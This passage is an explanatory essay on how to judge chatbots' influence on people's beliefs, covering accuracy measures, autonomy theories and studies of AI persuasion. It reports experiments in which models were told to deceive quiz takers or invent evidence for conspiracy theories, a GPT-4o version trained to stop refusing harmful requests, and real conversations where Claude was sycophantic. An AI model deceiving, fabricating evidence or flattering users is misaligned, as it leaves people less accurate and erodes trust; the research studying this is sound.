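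Another, more basic argument for judging a system by its effects is that they are the main reason to worry about its influence. If chatbots never changed what anyone believed or did, few people would test them for manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when manipulation harms someone, the harm plausibly makes it more wrong.

Rules about tactics can also forbid effective help, because plenty of decent influence doesn't work by argument. One of the encyclopedia's examples is appealing to the Golden Rule by getting someone to imagine being on the receiving end of her own behaviour. A strict rule against emotional appeals would prohibit this, along with graphic smoking warnings. Someone who judges by conduct can write a better rule, but to decide which appeals to ban, she will want to know how they affect people.

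### Veritism

In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed a version of the effects view for beliefs, which he called *veritism*. Goldman judges a social practice, such as a court's rules of evidence or a newspaper's reporting methods, by how far it leads people to true beliefs and away from errors on questions that interest them. On his scale, someone certain of a truth scores 1, someone with no view either way scores 0.5, and someone certain of the opposite scores 0. A practice does well if it raises people's average score across the cases in which they use it.

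A veritist does not object to persuasion itself. On this view, a chatbot does well to talk a patient out of a groundless fear and misses a chance to help if it politely leaves the fear in place. Sycophancy fails this test even when the user's position stays the same, because a user who becomes more confident in a mistaken belief has moved further from the truth.

Veritism covers only beliefs. The blood-pressure patient could understand the drug accurately and still fall and break her hip. An assessor who cares about her welfare would count the fall, so "judge it by its effects" is incomplete until the assessor says which effects count.

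### Belief change and accuracy gain

An assessor can use the *Brier score* to check whether people's beliefs have moved towards the truth. The score is the squared difference between a person's stated confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1, and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score means the person's confidence was closer to the truth.

Suppose a chatbot raises a patient's confidence in two claims by 15 percentage points each. The true claim is that her drug lowers the risk of a stroke, and the false one is that garlic capsules work just as well.

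| Claim | Confidence before | Confidence after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60% | 75% | (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 | (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 |
| False | 40% | 55% | (0 − 0.40)² = 0.16 | (0 − 0.55)² = 0.3025 |

A test of persuasion alone would give the same result for both conversations. Measured by Brier score, the first cut the patient's error by more than half and the second nearly doubled it.

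The second change is also bigger than the first (0.1425 compared with 0.0975), because squaring penalises large gaps more heavily. A chatbot that moved people 15 points towards whatever it argued for, and argued equally often for true and false claims, would therefore make them less accurate overall. With the starting points in the table, their average error would rise by 0.0225, which is 0.15 squared.

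On Goldman's scale, the gain and the loss would cancel out exactly. But the Brier score has an advantage when people report their own confidence, because it rewards them for reporting it honestly. Someone who is 60% sure of a claim can expect the best Brier score by saying "60%", whereas on Goldman's scale she could expect a better score by claiming to be certain.

### A quiz with unreliable partners

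A quiz makes accuracy easy to measure, since the researchers know the answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people online and ran their main experiment like this:

1. 888 people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered trivia, common illusions and forecasts of future events.
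2. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted with a partner about each question, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.
3. For each question, chance decided whether the partner had to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Only the partner knew which.
4. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

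The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI system and might not be helpful. The table gives the percentage of questions they answered correctly.

| | Partner argued for the right answer | Partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Claude raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for a wrong one. Human partners raised or lowered it by about 8. Because each correct answer earned money, Claude's deceptions also cost the quiz takers part of their pay.

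Without a baseline of people working alone, it is easy to overestimate or underestimate Claude's influence on quiz takers. When Claude argued for the right answer, they chose it 89% of the time, but most of them would have chosen it anyway. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, they chose it only 46% of the time, but people working alone got only about 30% of the answers wrong.

Liu and colleagues point out that accuracy had far more room to fall than to rise, because 70% of answers were already right. It would therefore be rash to conclude that Claude was better at deceiving than at informing. A follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions had the same problem. Truthful arguments raised accuracy by 8.3 points from a baseline of 75.3%, and deceptive ones lowered it by 17.5 points.

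The quiz suits the effects view well because a single number can summarize most of what matters. The questions had definite answers, and the quiz takers wanted to get them right and had little reason to hold on to a wrong answer. People are often much more attached to their beliefs than the quiz takers were to their answers.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists thought that evidence would do little to change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories, because the beliefs meet needs such as control or certainty. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that the evidence believers had been given was too general. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Each person then rated a summary of the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100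 (definitely true).

Some participants then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The researchers gave the model each person's reasons for believing the theory and told it to persuade them that the theory was wrong. Participants in the control group talked with the model about something unrelated. In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. More than a quarter of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the second experiment, the difference in belief reduction was 12.3 points.

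The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old beliefs. About 14% of people didn't complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their original views, the average effect would still have been 12.7 points.

These are the figures as first published. A September 2026 correction to the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), lowers the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The correction doesn't change the main result, a fall in belief of about 20% that remained two months later.

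A veritist would count this as a clear success, provided the theories were false and the chatbot hadn't replaced them with new errors. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot claims they examined as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

The study also shows the danger of broad rules about tactics. The model had instructions to change people's minds, and it tailored its arguments to each person. A developer that banned either practice outright would have prevented the conversations.

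A later experiment shows that judging an AI system only by its effects on beliefs can also miss problems with its conduct. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that the chatbot was a human expert. It reduced unfounded beliefs about as much whether or not it was described this way, with no significant difference, so the false description did no detectable harm to participants' beliefs. Someone who judges by conduct would still object to a chatbot that posed as a human expert in ordinary use, and could add that the pretence was unnecessary because the arguments worked without it.

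### Talking people into them

Measuring belief change would be nearly as good as measuring accuracy if AI systems were persuasive only when they argued for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI persuasion is limited in this way in four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory.

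Three of the studies used GPT-4o. The first used a version that FAR.AI had trained to stop refusing harmful requests, and the second used the standard model. In both, the researchers allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. The third also used the standard model, but with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table gives the average change in belief.

| Version of GPT-4o | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
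|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When allowed to lie, the chatbot was about as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so people who came to believe a theory more strongly nearly always became less accurate. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the standard model gave her made-up evidence. Her Brier score went from 0.24 to 0.98, almost the worst possible.

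Instructing the chatbot to be accurate cut its power to mislead by roughly two-thirds and had little effect on its power to debunk. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. This happened about 15% of the time, and belief then fell by an average of 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it was still less persuasive than it had been without the accuracy instruction. The researchers hadn't registered this third study in advance, so its results are more tentative than those of the other studies.

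For someone who judges by conduct, it is encouraging that a simple rule about honesty greatly reduced the effect. But some of the effect remained, because the model could still pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them. In the quarter of each study's conversations with the most accurate claims, an assessor who checked the claims one at a time would have passed most of them. Yet belief in the theories still rose in those conversations, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three studies.

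The fourth study gave newer models from different companies the same prompts, again with permission to invent evidence. Belief in the theories rose by 23.2 points after people talked with Claude Opus 4.6, by 20.9 with Grok 4 and by 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by 14.0 points with GPT-5.2, because that model usually argued against the theory despite its instructions.

Users' ratings of the chatbot would be a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. In the first two studies, people rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it was promoting a conspiracy theory than when it was debunking one. An analysis that pooled all four studies, but excluded conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions, found higher ratings for the debunking chatbot. In either case, an assessor can't tell from a good rating whether the user has learned something true.

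A conversation can also affect people's beliefs and their public statements differently. In the fourth study, promoting the theory changed beliefs about as much as debunking it did, but had less effect on what people would say publicly. Participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The share of people who would publicly support the theory fell by about 24 percentage points after debunking. After promotion, it rose by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, and neither rise was statistically significant. People seem to be more careful about what they tell others than about what they privately believe. An assessor who looked only at the posts would have thought these chatbots fairly harmless, despite their effect on beliefs.

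### When manipulation helps the person manipulated

The hardest case for judging influence by its effects is manipulation that turns out well. For example, a friend might manipulate a woman into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner. She is safer as a result, but honest help still seems better.

Someone who judges by effects can partly explain this by comparing the manipulation with the alternatives. It worked out much better than letting her go back, but it was riskier than an honest conversation that would also have worked. She might find out and stop trusting one of the few people she can turn to, or he might get used to handling her this way. If honesty was available and would have worked, someone who judges by effects can recommend it too.

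Suppose we remove these risks, so that honest advice would have failed, she never finds out, and the friend never does it again. Then the effects view gives no reason to object to what he did. Many people will agree that he did the right thing but still feel that he had to do something regrettable to achieve it. A defender of the effects view can reply that this feeling is a useful habit, formed in ordinary cases where manipulation does carry risks, and that it doesn't apply here.

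An assessor might instead count the woman's temporary loss of control over her decision as a bad effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument by people who explain the wrong of manipulation in terms of autonomy. They can hold that the friend briefly undermines the woman's autonomy but protects it in the long run. This verdict is plausible, but if being manipulated is itself a bad effect, the assessor has to identify manipulation before she can add up the effects, and all the disputes about its definition return.

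Veritism does no better with this case, because its verdict depends on whether the woman ends up with a false belief, which seems beside the point. If the friend falsely tells her that her former partner has found someone else, the false belief counts against him under veritism, however much safer she is. But veritism gives no grounds for criticizing him if he works on her guilt using only true statements and she ends up with no false beliefs.

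The case is less awkward when the manipulator is a chatbot. The friend knows the woman and what her partner did, whereas a chatbot usually has only a few minutes of one side of the story. If it used the same tactic on everyone considering going back to a partner, it would push some people out of relationships that were good for them. Someone who judges by effects can therefore support a firm rule against manipulation by chatbots. Her support would depend on the facts, so she would have to reconsider if a system became very good at telling the cases apart.

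The objection is a good reason to doubt that only effects matter, but not a reason to stop measuring them, since even the friend's defenders rely on the claim that the woman ended up safer.

### Practical limits

Researchers can't ethically cause the harms that would matter most. For example, they can't persuade patients to stop taking their medicine to see how many have strokes. The precautions Costello and colleagues took in the 2026 studies included warning participants on the consent form that information might be inaccurate. People who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory also talked afterwards with a second chatbot that corrected the false claims. In the first study, this second conversation lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people more sceptical than they had been at the start.

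The correction protected the participants, but it meant that nobody could find out how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The 2024 study could follow people for two months because it was trying to make their beliefs more accurate. False beliefs might fade sooner than those more accurate ones did, if people came across evidence against them, or they might lead people to sources that reinforced them.

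Researchers can get round the problem by lowering the stakes. A wrong answer in a quiz costs a little money, and they can measure the loss exactly. But the results may not carry over to decisions about medicine or abusive partners, where people have more to lose and may think harder.

A short study can also make a first impression look like a lasting effect. Liu and colleagues did not follow people up after their ten-question quiz, but they found that Claude's influence changed even during it. On the first question, quiz takers went along with Claude about 13 percentage points more often than with a human partner, and this gap shrank by about a point with each further question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. People who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one were less willing to go along with it afterwards, apparently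 because they had learned that it was unreliable. A study with a single question would have overestimated Claude's advantage, and a chatbot that deceived people only occasionally might have kept their trust for longer.

An average can hide harm to some people. If 90 users in 100 each become 5 points more accurate and the other 10 each become 30 points less accurate, the average gain is 1.5 points. In the quiz, each partner argued for the right answer about half the time, so the average of Claude's two accuracy figures is roughly 69%, close to the 70% that people scored alone. Someone who saw only this average would conclude that Claude made almost no difference, although it helped people on some questions and misled them on others.

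Researchers can report the spread of results as well as the average. Costello and colleagues did this for the first 2026 study. The average shifts were similar whether the chatbot argued for or against a conspiracy theory, but 16% of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against one, compared with 7% when it argued for one. They also found that people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent users were harder to move. These findings help identify groups that may need protection, but they can't establish which individuals a chatbot harmed.

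To measure how accurate people's beliefs are, researchers also need an agreed answer, which many political and moral questions lack.

Developers in particular may replace a model before a study of its effects is finished. While Costello and colleagues were collecting data for their fourth study, Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with a newer version. A two-month follow-up of a model's users may therefore describe a product that is no longer available, and GPT-5.2 differed enough from its rivals that an assessor can infer little about one model from another's results. Developers could use slower experiments on people to learn which kinds of model conduct do damage, then check each new version for that conduct. This would work only if the conduct reliably predicts the damage.

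## The case for judging how people come to their conclusions

Suppose two patients get the same candid answer from a chatbot about a blood-pressure drug. One reads all of it and the other reads only the last line, but both correctly conclude that the drug would suit them. A month later, each goes to buy a common painkiller that can weaken the drug's effect. The patient who read the whole answer remembers the chatbot's warning about it and asks the pharmacist for something else, while the other, who never saw the warning, buys the painkiller.

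On the third view, an assessor should find out whether a person reasoned her way to her belief, and whether she would endorse how she reached it if she knew everything that had influenced her. Knowing the reasons has a practical benefit, as it did with the painkiller. Someone who judges by effects can accept that and measure for longer. But defenders of the third view usually think it also matters in itself that people govern their own thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Massimo Renzo's view that manipulation can make someone fall short even when she does the right thing, because she does it for the wrong reason. For example, a patient might take a suitable drug only because a chatbot made her feel guilty.

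### When a belief is someone's own

Philosophers have mostly used accounts of autonomy to explain when a desire or value is a person's own, but they carry over fairly well to beliefs. On *endorsement* accounts, whether a desire is a person's own depends on what the person now thinks of it. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's deeper values. Odysseus used this capacity when he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders, giving up some freedom for reasons of his own. In the same way, a patient can autonomously decide to follow her doctor's advice without checking it.

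Endorsement is not enough if the influence also produced the endorsement. A chatbot might persuade a user that every other source is lying to her, so that she believes the chatbot and approves of relying on it. Dworkin therefore requires *procedural independence*: manipulation, deception and similar influences must not have distorted the person's reflection. To apply this requirement, an assessor must already know which influences distort reflection.

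Endorsement theories may also lead to a regress. If a desire belongs to a person only because she endorses it, something must also make the endorsement hers, and so on without end. This is one of three problems the philosopher Sarah Buss finds in such theories. *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) defends Gary Watson's version, which appeals to a person's judgement of what is worth doing instead of to a further desire.

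*Historical* accounts look at how the desire or belief arose. In a 1991 paper, John Christman proposed roughly that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Suppose a chatbot steered the patient towards a drug, using only true statements, because the manufacturer had paid the developer. If she would have resisted had she known this, her belief fails the test, even if the drug is right for her.

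Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) gives a well-known argument that a person's autonomy depends partly on how they acquired their values. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth has other interests, so the dean hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values while she sleeps. Beth then examines her new values and wholeheartedly endorses them. Mele argues that she still does not hold them autonomously, because the brainwashing bypassed her ability to control her own mental life and she cannot now get rid of them.

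An assessor who only interviewed Ann and Beth would find no difference between them, so she would need a record of how each came to hold her values. A chatbot can't do in ten minutes what the brainwashers did, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers have asked whether ordinary manipulation has a similar, smaller effect. Their example supports keeping transcripts, but it doesn't show that a guilt trip damages anyone's autonomy very much.

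### Teaching and indoctrination

Philosophers of education have spent decades on a similar problem, because schools have to change what children believe and also prepare them to think for themselves. In *The Language of Education* (1960), Israel Scheffler argued that to teach someone is, at some points at least, to submit to her understanding and independent judgement. The teacher has to give reasons when the pupil asks for them and take her objections seriously. Getting pupils to believe true things by tricks or threats is not teaching in this sense. By Scheffler's standard, a chatbot that repeats its conclusion more warmly each time a user objects isn't teaching that user either.

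Indoctrination is the usual name for what goes wrong, but philosophers disagree about how to define it. Writers such as John White and Ivan Snook define it by *intention*. On their view, a teacher indoctrinates if he means his pupils to hold a belief regardless of the evidence. This seems to excuse a teacher in a one-party state who sincerely believes the party's version of history and thinks he is educating people, although his pupils may end up just as closed-minded.

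Another option is to define indoctrination by the teacher's *method*, such as drilling pupils or forbidding questions. But children learn their times tables by drill, and small children have to accept many things before they can weigh reasons. Antony Flew looked instead at *content*, and held that people indoctrinate when they implant doctrines that are false or not known to be true. This definition covers the party's history but not a biology teacher who gets pupils to accept evolution blindly.

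In *Educating Reason* (1988), Harvey Siegel judges indoctrination mainly by its outcome, meaning how the pupil ends up holding the belief. She has been indoctrinated if she holds it without regard to evidence, so that counterevidence wouldn't change her mind. On this view, giving small children beliefs without reasons need not be indoctrination if it helps them become able to judge reasons later.

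The outcome Siegel describes is different from accuracy. A chatbot that convinced people only of truths but left them unresponsive to evidence would score very well on accuracy gain and badly by his standard. His account seems the most useful of the four for assessing chatbots, because an assessor can apply it without determining what the system intended or whether the content is true. The assessor would still need a baseline, since even an excellent tutor may have a pupil who clings to her beliefs.

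### Buss's objection

Buss argues that the value of autonomy has "relatively little to do" with why we should avoid manipulating or deceiving people. She points out that manipulation leaves its target able to choose, and usually depends on the target making a choice. If a chatbot frightens a patient into starting a drug, the patient still has to decide to start it. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would have reason to reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate through behaviour that fits the description of manipulation rather well.

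One reply is that autonomy requires more than being able to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with false beliefs may keep her own values and reason well, yet be less able to achieve the goals she has set herself. The philosopher Joseph Raz accepts that manipulation does not interfere with a person's options, but says that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Renzo agrees with Buss that the target keeps her capacity to respond to reasons, but thinks manipulation is wrong because the manipulator exploits that capacity for his own ends. Martin and Strudler, in *Much Ado About Truth*, also reject Buss's claim that autonomy does little to explain what is wrong with deception.

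These replies answer Buss's point about choice fairly well, but her point about love is harder to dismiss. Defenders of autonomy can say that manipulation is not wrong if an autonomous person would accept it, and that a couple who flirt have accepted it. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice has not agreed to anything like flirtation. But defenders who give this reply concede that an assessor can't count every departure from cool reasoning as damage. The assessor has to find out which kinds of influence users would accept if they understood them, which is close to Christman's test.

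Manipulation can also improve someone's reasoning in the long run. A teacher might manipulate a student into taking a course that makes her much better at thinking critically about her own life. An assessor who tested only how well the student reasoned at the end of the year would rate the teacher's influence highly. Assessors who take the third view therefore have to examine how a person reached a particular decision as well as how well she can reason afterwards.

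### Persuasion without deception

As people take in what someone tells them, they also check it for reasons to doubt it. The psychologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues call this defence *epistemic vigilance*. A listener notices whether the speaker seems competent and well-meaning, whether he hesitates, and whether his claims fit with what she already knows. If nothing triggers doubt, she tends to accept what she hears.

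Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes that chatbots can get past this defence without deceiving anyone. People who speak fluently about a complicated subject have usually thought about it, but a language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. Giving patient, personal attention takes a human adviser time and effort, but takes a chatbot almost none. A chatbot also has no visible stake in being believed, whereas people know that a car dealer wants to sell them a car. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals", because the system really has them but they don't indicate what they would in a person.

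The hypothesis includes two other ways a chatbot might weaken a user's caution. The user may rely on the chatbot to check its answers as well as give them, and training on users' approval may make the chatbot sycophantic. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated people may be more vulnerable. He accepts that lowered caution can sometimes help, as when someone who can't afford a lawyer accepts a clear and accurate answer, but he worries that people who get into the habit of accepting good answers will accept bad ones too.

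If Maynard is right, a system could pass every check on its conduct and still leave people worse at judging what it tells them. But the experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that his mechanism explains only part of chatbots' influence. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became far less persuasive when arguing for the theories. It presumably wrote just as fluently, so the content of its arguments must have mattered a good deal.

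People may also be able to learn caution. Maynard notes that people learned to distrust advertising over the twentieth century and might learn to adjust to chatbots too. Two earlier results offer some support for this. In the quiz, people who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one were later less willing to follow Claude, and in one of the conspiracy studies, frequent users of AI were harder to move. Neither study tested the hypothesis directly, though. A direct test might give people fluent and halting versions of the same arguments, some sound and some unsound, and measure whether fluency made the unsound ones harder to spot.

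### Questions without an agreed answer

Looking at how people reach their conclusions is most useful when they can't agree which conclusion is correct. An assessor can't measure whether someone's views about a wealth tax have become more accurate, but people who disagree about the tax may still agree on a fair way to think about it. *Deliberative polls*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, are meant to provide a fair way. A random, representative sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the survey again.

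Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, use the changes of opinion in these polls as a standard for judging chatbots. Their procedure was as follows:

1. They took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. Half of the 12 topics concerned AI chatbots, and the rest included taxes, voting and energy.
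2. They recruited 4,088 other Americans, who rated their support for the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10.
3. Three-quarters of these people discussed the topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone. The remaining quarter talked with a model about travel.
4. Everyone rated the proposals again, and the researchers compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll.

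Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with a chatbot. If there were no connection, an association this strong would turn up about 2% of the time for the general policy questions and 1% for the questions about chatbots. The researchers found no such association among people who had talked about travel, but that group was only a third the size of the other, so a weak association would have been harder to detect. The six models had very similar effects on people's views.

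About 44% of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. On average, individual ratings moved by 0.94 points on the general questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. Some of this movement is probably noise, since people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice.

In the deliberative polls on general policy, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points, but after the chatbot conversations it was practically unchanged. People's views also became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the control group. Deliberative polls put people in a room with others who disagree with them, unlike private conversations with a polite chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the difference, but they didn't test the idea.

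### What DeliberationBench can't measure

Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because its standard comes from a procedure that people of different political views can accept. But they still measure an effect, comparing how people's opinions changed without observing how anyone reasoned. Two of the researchers' own worries follow from this. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that a model could move users in the right direction with faulty arguments or only one side of the story. They also say that developers shouldn't train models to match the polls.

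The comparison also reveals little about how strongly a model influences people. For example, a poll might change average support for three proposals by +1.0, +0.4 and −0.8 points, while one chatbot changes it by +0.5, +0.2 and −0.4, and another by +2.0, +0.8 and −1.6. Both chatbots' results correlate perfectly with the poll's, although the second chatbot changed support four times as much as the first. An assessor would have to check the size of the changes separately.

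The standard itself also has weaknesses. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and they can't be completely neutral. A different random sample of citizens might have changed its mind in other ways. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. Perhaps most awkwardly, a chatbot could do better than a poll by giving people an important fact that the briefing materials omitted, and it would get a worse score as a result. Hewitt and colleagues sensibly recommend investigating large differences one at a time, especially where a model's influence would benefit the company that made it.

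Kroner Dale and colleagues hope to make the benchmark cheaper by testing new models on simulated users and running an experiment on people only when the simulation shows something unusual. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gives reason for caution. It used AI agents built from the records of real survey respondents to simulate a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the participants' starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. Simulating one person's conversation with a chatbot may be easier than simulating a citizens' assembly, but developers would first need to check the simulated users against real people.

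Researchers could build a benchmark closer to the third view by studying what happens inside a discussion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links features of group transcripts from deliberative polls, including Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, to later changes of opinion. A similar analysis of conversations with chatbots could test whether people changed their minds after hearing new reasons or after hearing praise.

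### Even-handed answers

Developers have mostly tested political influence more simply, by checking whether a model's answers favour one side. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded to lean left, right or neither. A grading model checked the answers for faults such as stating a political opinion as the tested model's own, covering only one side, or amplifying the user's slant. In November Anthropic published a test that uses paired requests, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. The grader checks whether the model helps equally thoroughly with both.

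Such tests measure how a model behaves. They cost little enough to repeat for every new model, and they can detect a model that writes a strong essay for one party and a weak one for the other. But they don't show whether anyone's opinion changes, and a model can score well on them by presenting false balance.

Another approach is to ask people how politically slanted a model's answers seem. In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models. People perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed. Perceived slant matters if people of all parties are to trust a chatbot, but it is a doubtful guide to influence. In the DeliberationBench experiment, participants rated GPT-5's replies as less accurate and less compelling than those of most other models, yet GPT-5 changed their views about as much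 as those models did.

An assessor could reasonably screen every new version of a model with even-handedness tests and, less often, compare the opinion shifts it produces with those in a deliberative poll. If a model passed the tests but moved opinion in the opposite direction to the poll, the assessor would have good reason to read the conversations.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people hand over their judgement outside a study. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. This definition draws on both accuracy and autonomy.

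A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
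|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's view of right and wrong | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions to Claude, across different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also varies by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

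In the conversations that risked distorting beliefs, Claude seldom invented facts. More often it agreed too readily with the user, for example by treating ordinary coincidences as proof that someone was stalking the user. In the other two categories, it typically judged people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote complete messages for users to send to partners and relatives. Users usually asked for this because they wanted to know whether they were in the wrong or what to say, and they rarely questioned the answer.

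This is hard to describe as manipulation, because nobody pushed the users towards a goal they didn't share. It is also hard to judge by conduct alone, since the same draft message could help one person say what she means and replace another person's judgement. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. Nor is losing a skill, unless a person needs it to see her situation accurately or act on her values. For example, most people who use GPS have no less control over their lives because they can't navigate by the stars.

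In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average in all three categories. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it at once, and a recurring complaint was "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably.

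A simple version of the endorsement test would therefore fail in the cases where it is needed most. Someone who still believes the delusion will approve of the conversation that confirmed it. Her approval would mean more if she gave it after learning what the chatbot had got wrong, as Christman's account would require. The ratings also create a risk for developers who train models on them. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score replies during training and found that it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

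The rates are rough. Anthropic was studying its own product with its own models. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a one-level error can mean rating a moderate case as mild. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in the sample of conversations that users rated, though this may reflect changes in who gives ratings. The study also examined each conversation separately. If someone got good advice every day and gradually stopped thinking decisions through, each conversation might look harmless. Detecting this form of belief offloading takes evidence over a longer period.

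### Measuring reasoning directly

Neither opinion shifts nor transcripts show whether someone holds a belief because of the reasons for it. Asking the person isn't reliable either, because people are often poor judges of what influenced them. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people tend to give a plausible explanation instead of the real one. A chatbot makes the problem worse by supplying good reasons that a user can repeat without having weighed them.

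A better measure would test whether a user's belief responds to reasons the chatbot didn't mention. Suppose 200 patients decide to take a drug after talking with a chatbot. A researcher asks half of them, chosen at random, what they would do if they learned that the trials had excluded people with their kidney condition. She asks the other half what they would do if they learned that the manufacturer had changed the packaging. If 60 of the first 100 would reconsider and 10 of the second, the difference is 50 percentage points. If people who decided after reading a leaflet show a difference of 65 points, the chatbot has left its users less responsive to reasons than the leaflet left its readers, even if both groups chose the drug equally often.

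The researcher could add a test of endorsement by showing people how the chatbot had influenced them, including any instructions it had and anything important it left out. Some people would probably lose confidence just because they learned that a company was trying to influence them, so she would need a comparison group who saw the same kind of disclosure about a candid conversation. She should also repeat both tests some weeks later, without the chatbot's help.

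This standard would be too demanding if it required people to work out every conclusion for themselves. Most patients can't evaluate a clinical trial and have good reason to rely on someone who can. A fairer test for them is whether they adjust their trust in a source to the evidence of its reliability. A researcher could let people see a chatbot do well on questions about common drugs and badly on questions about rare ones, then measure whether they rely on it less for the rare ones. People who did would still be using their own judgement, even if they couldn't explain how the drugs work.

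## Whether a system without clear intentions can manipulate

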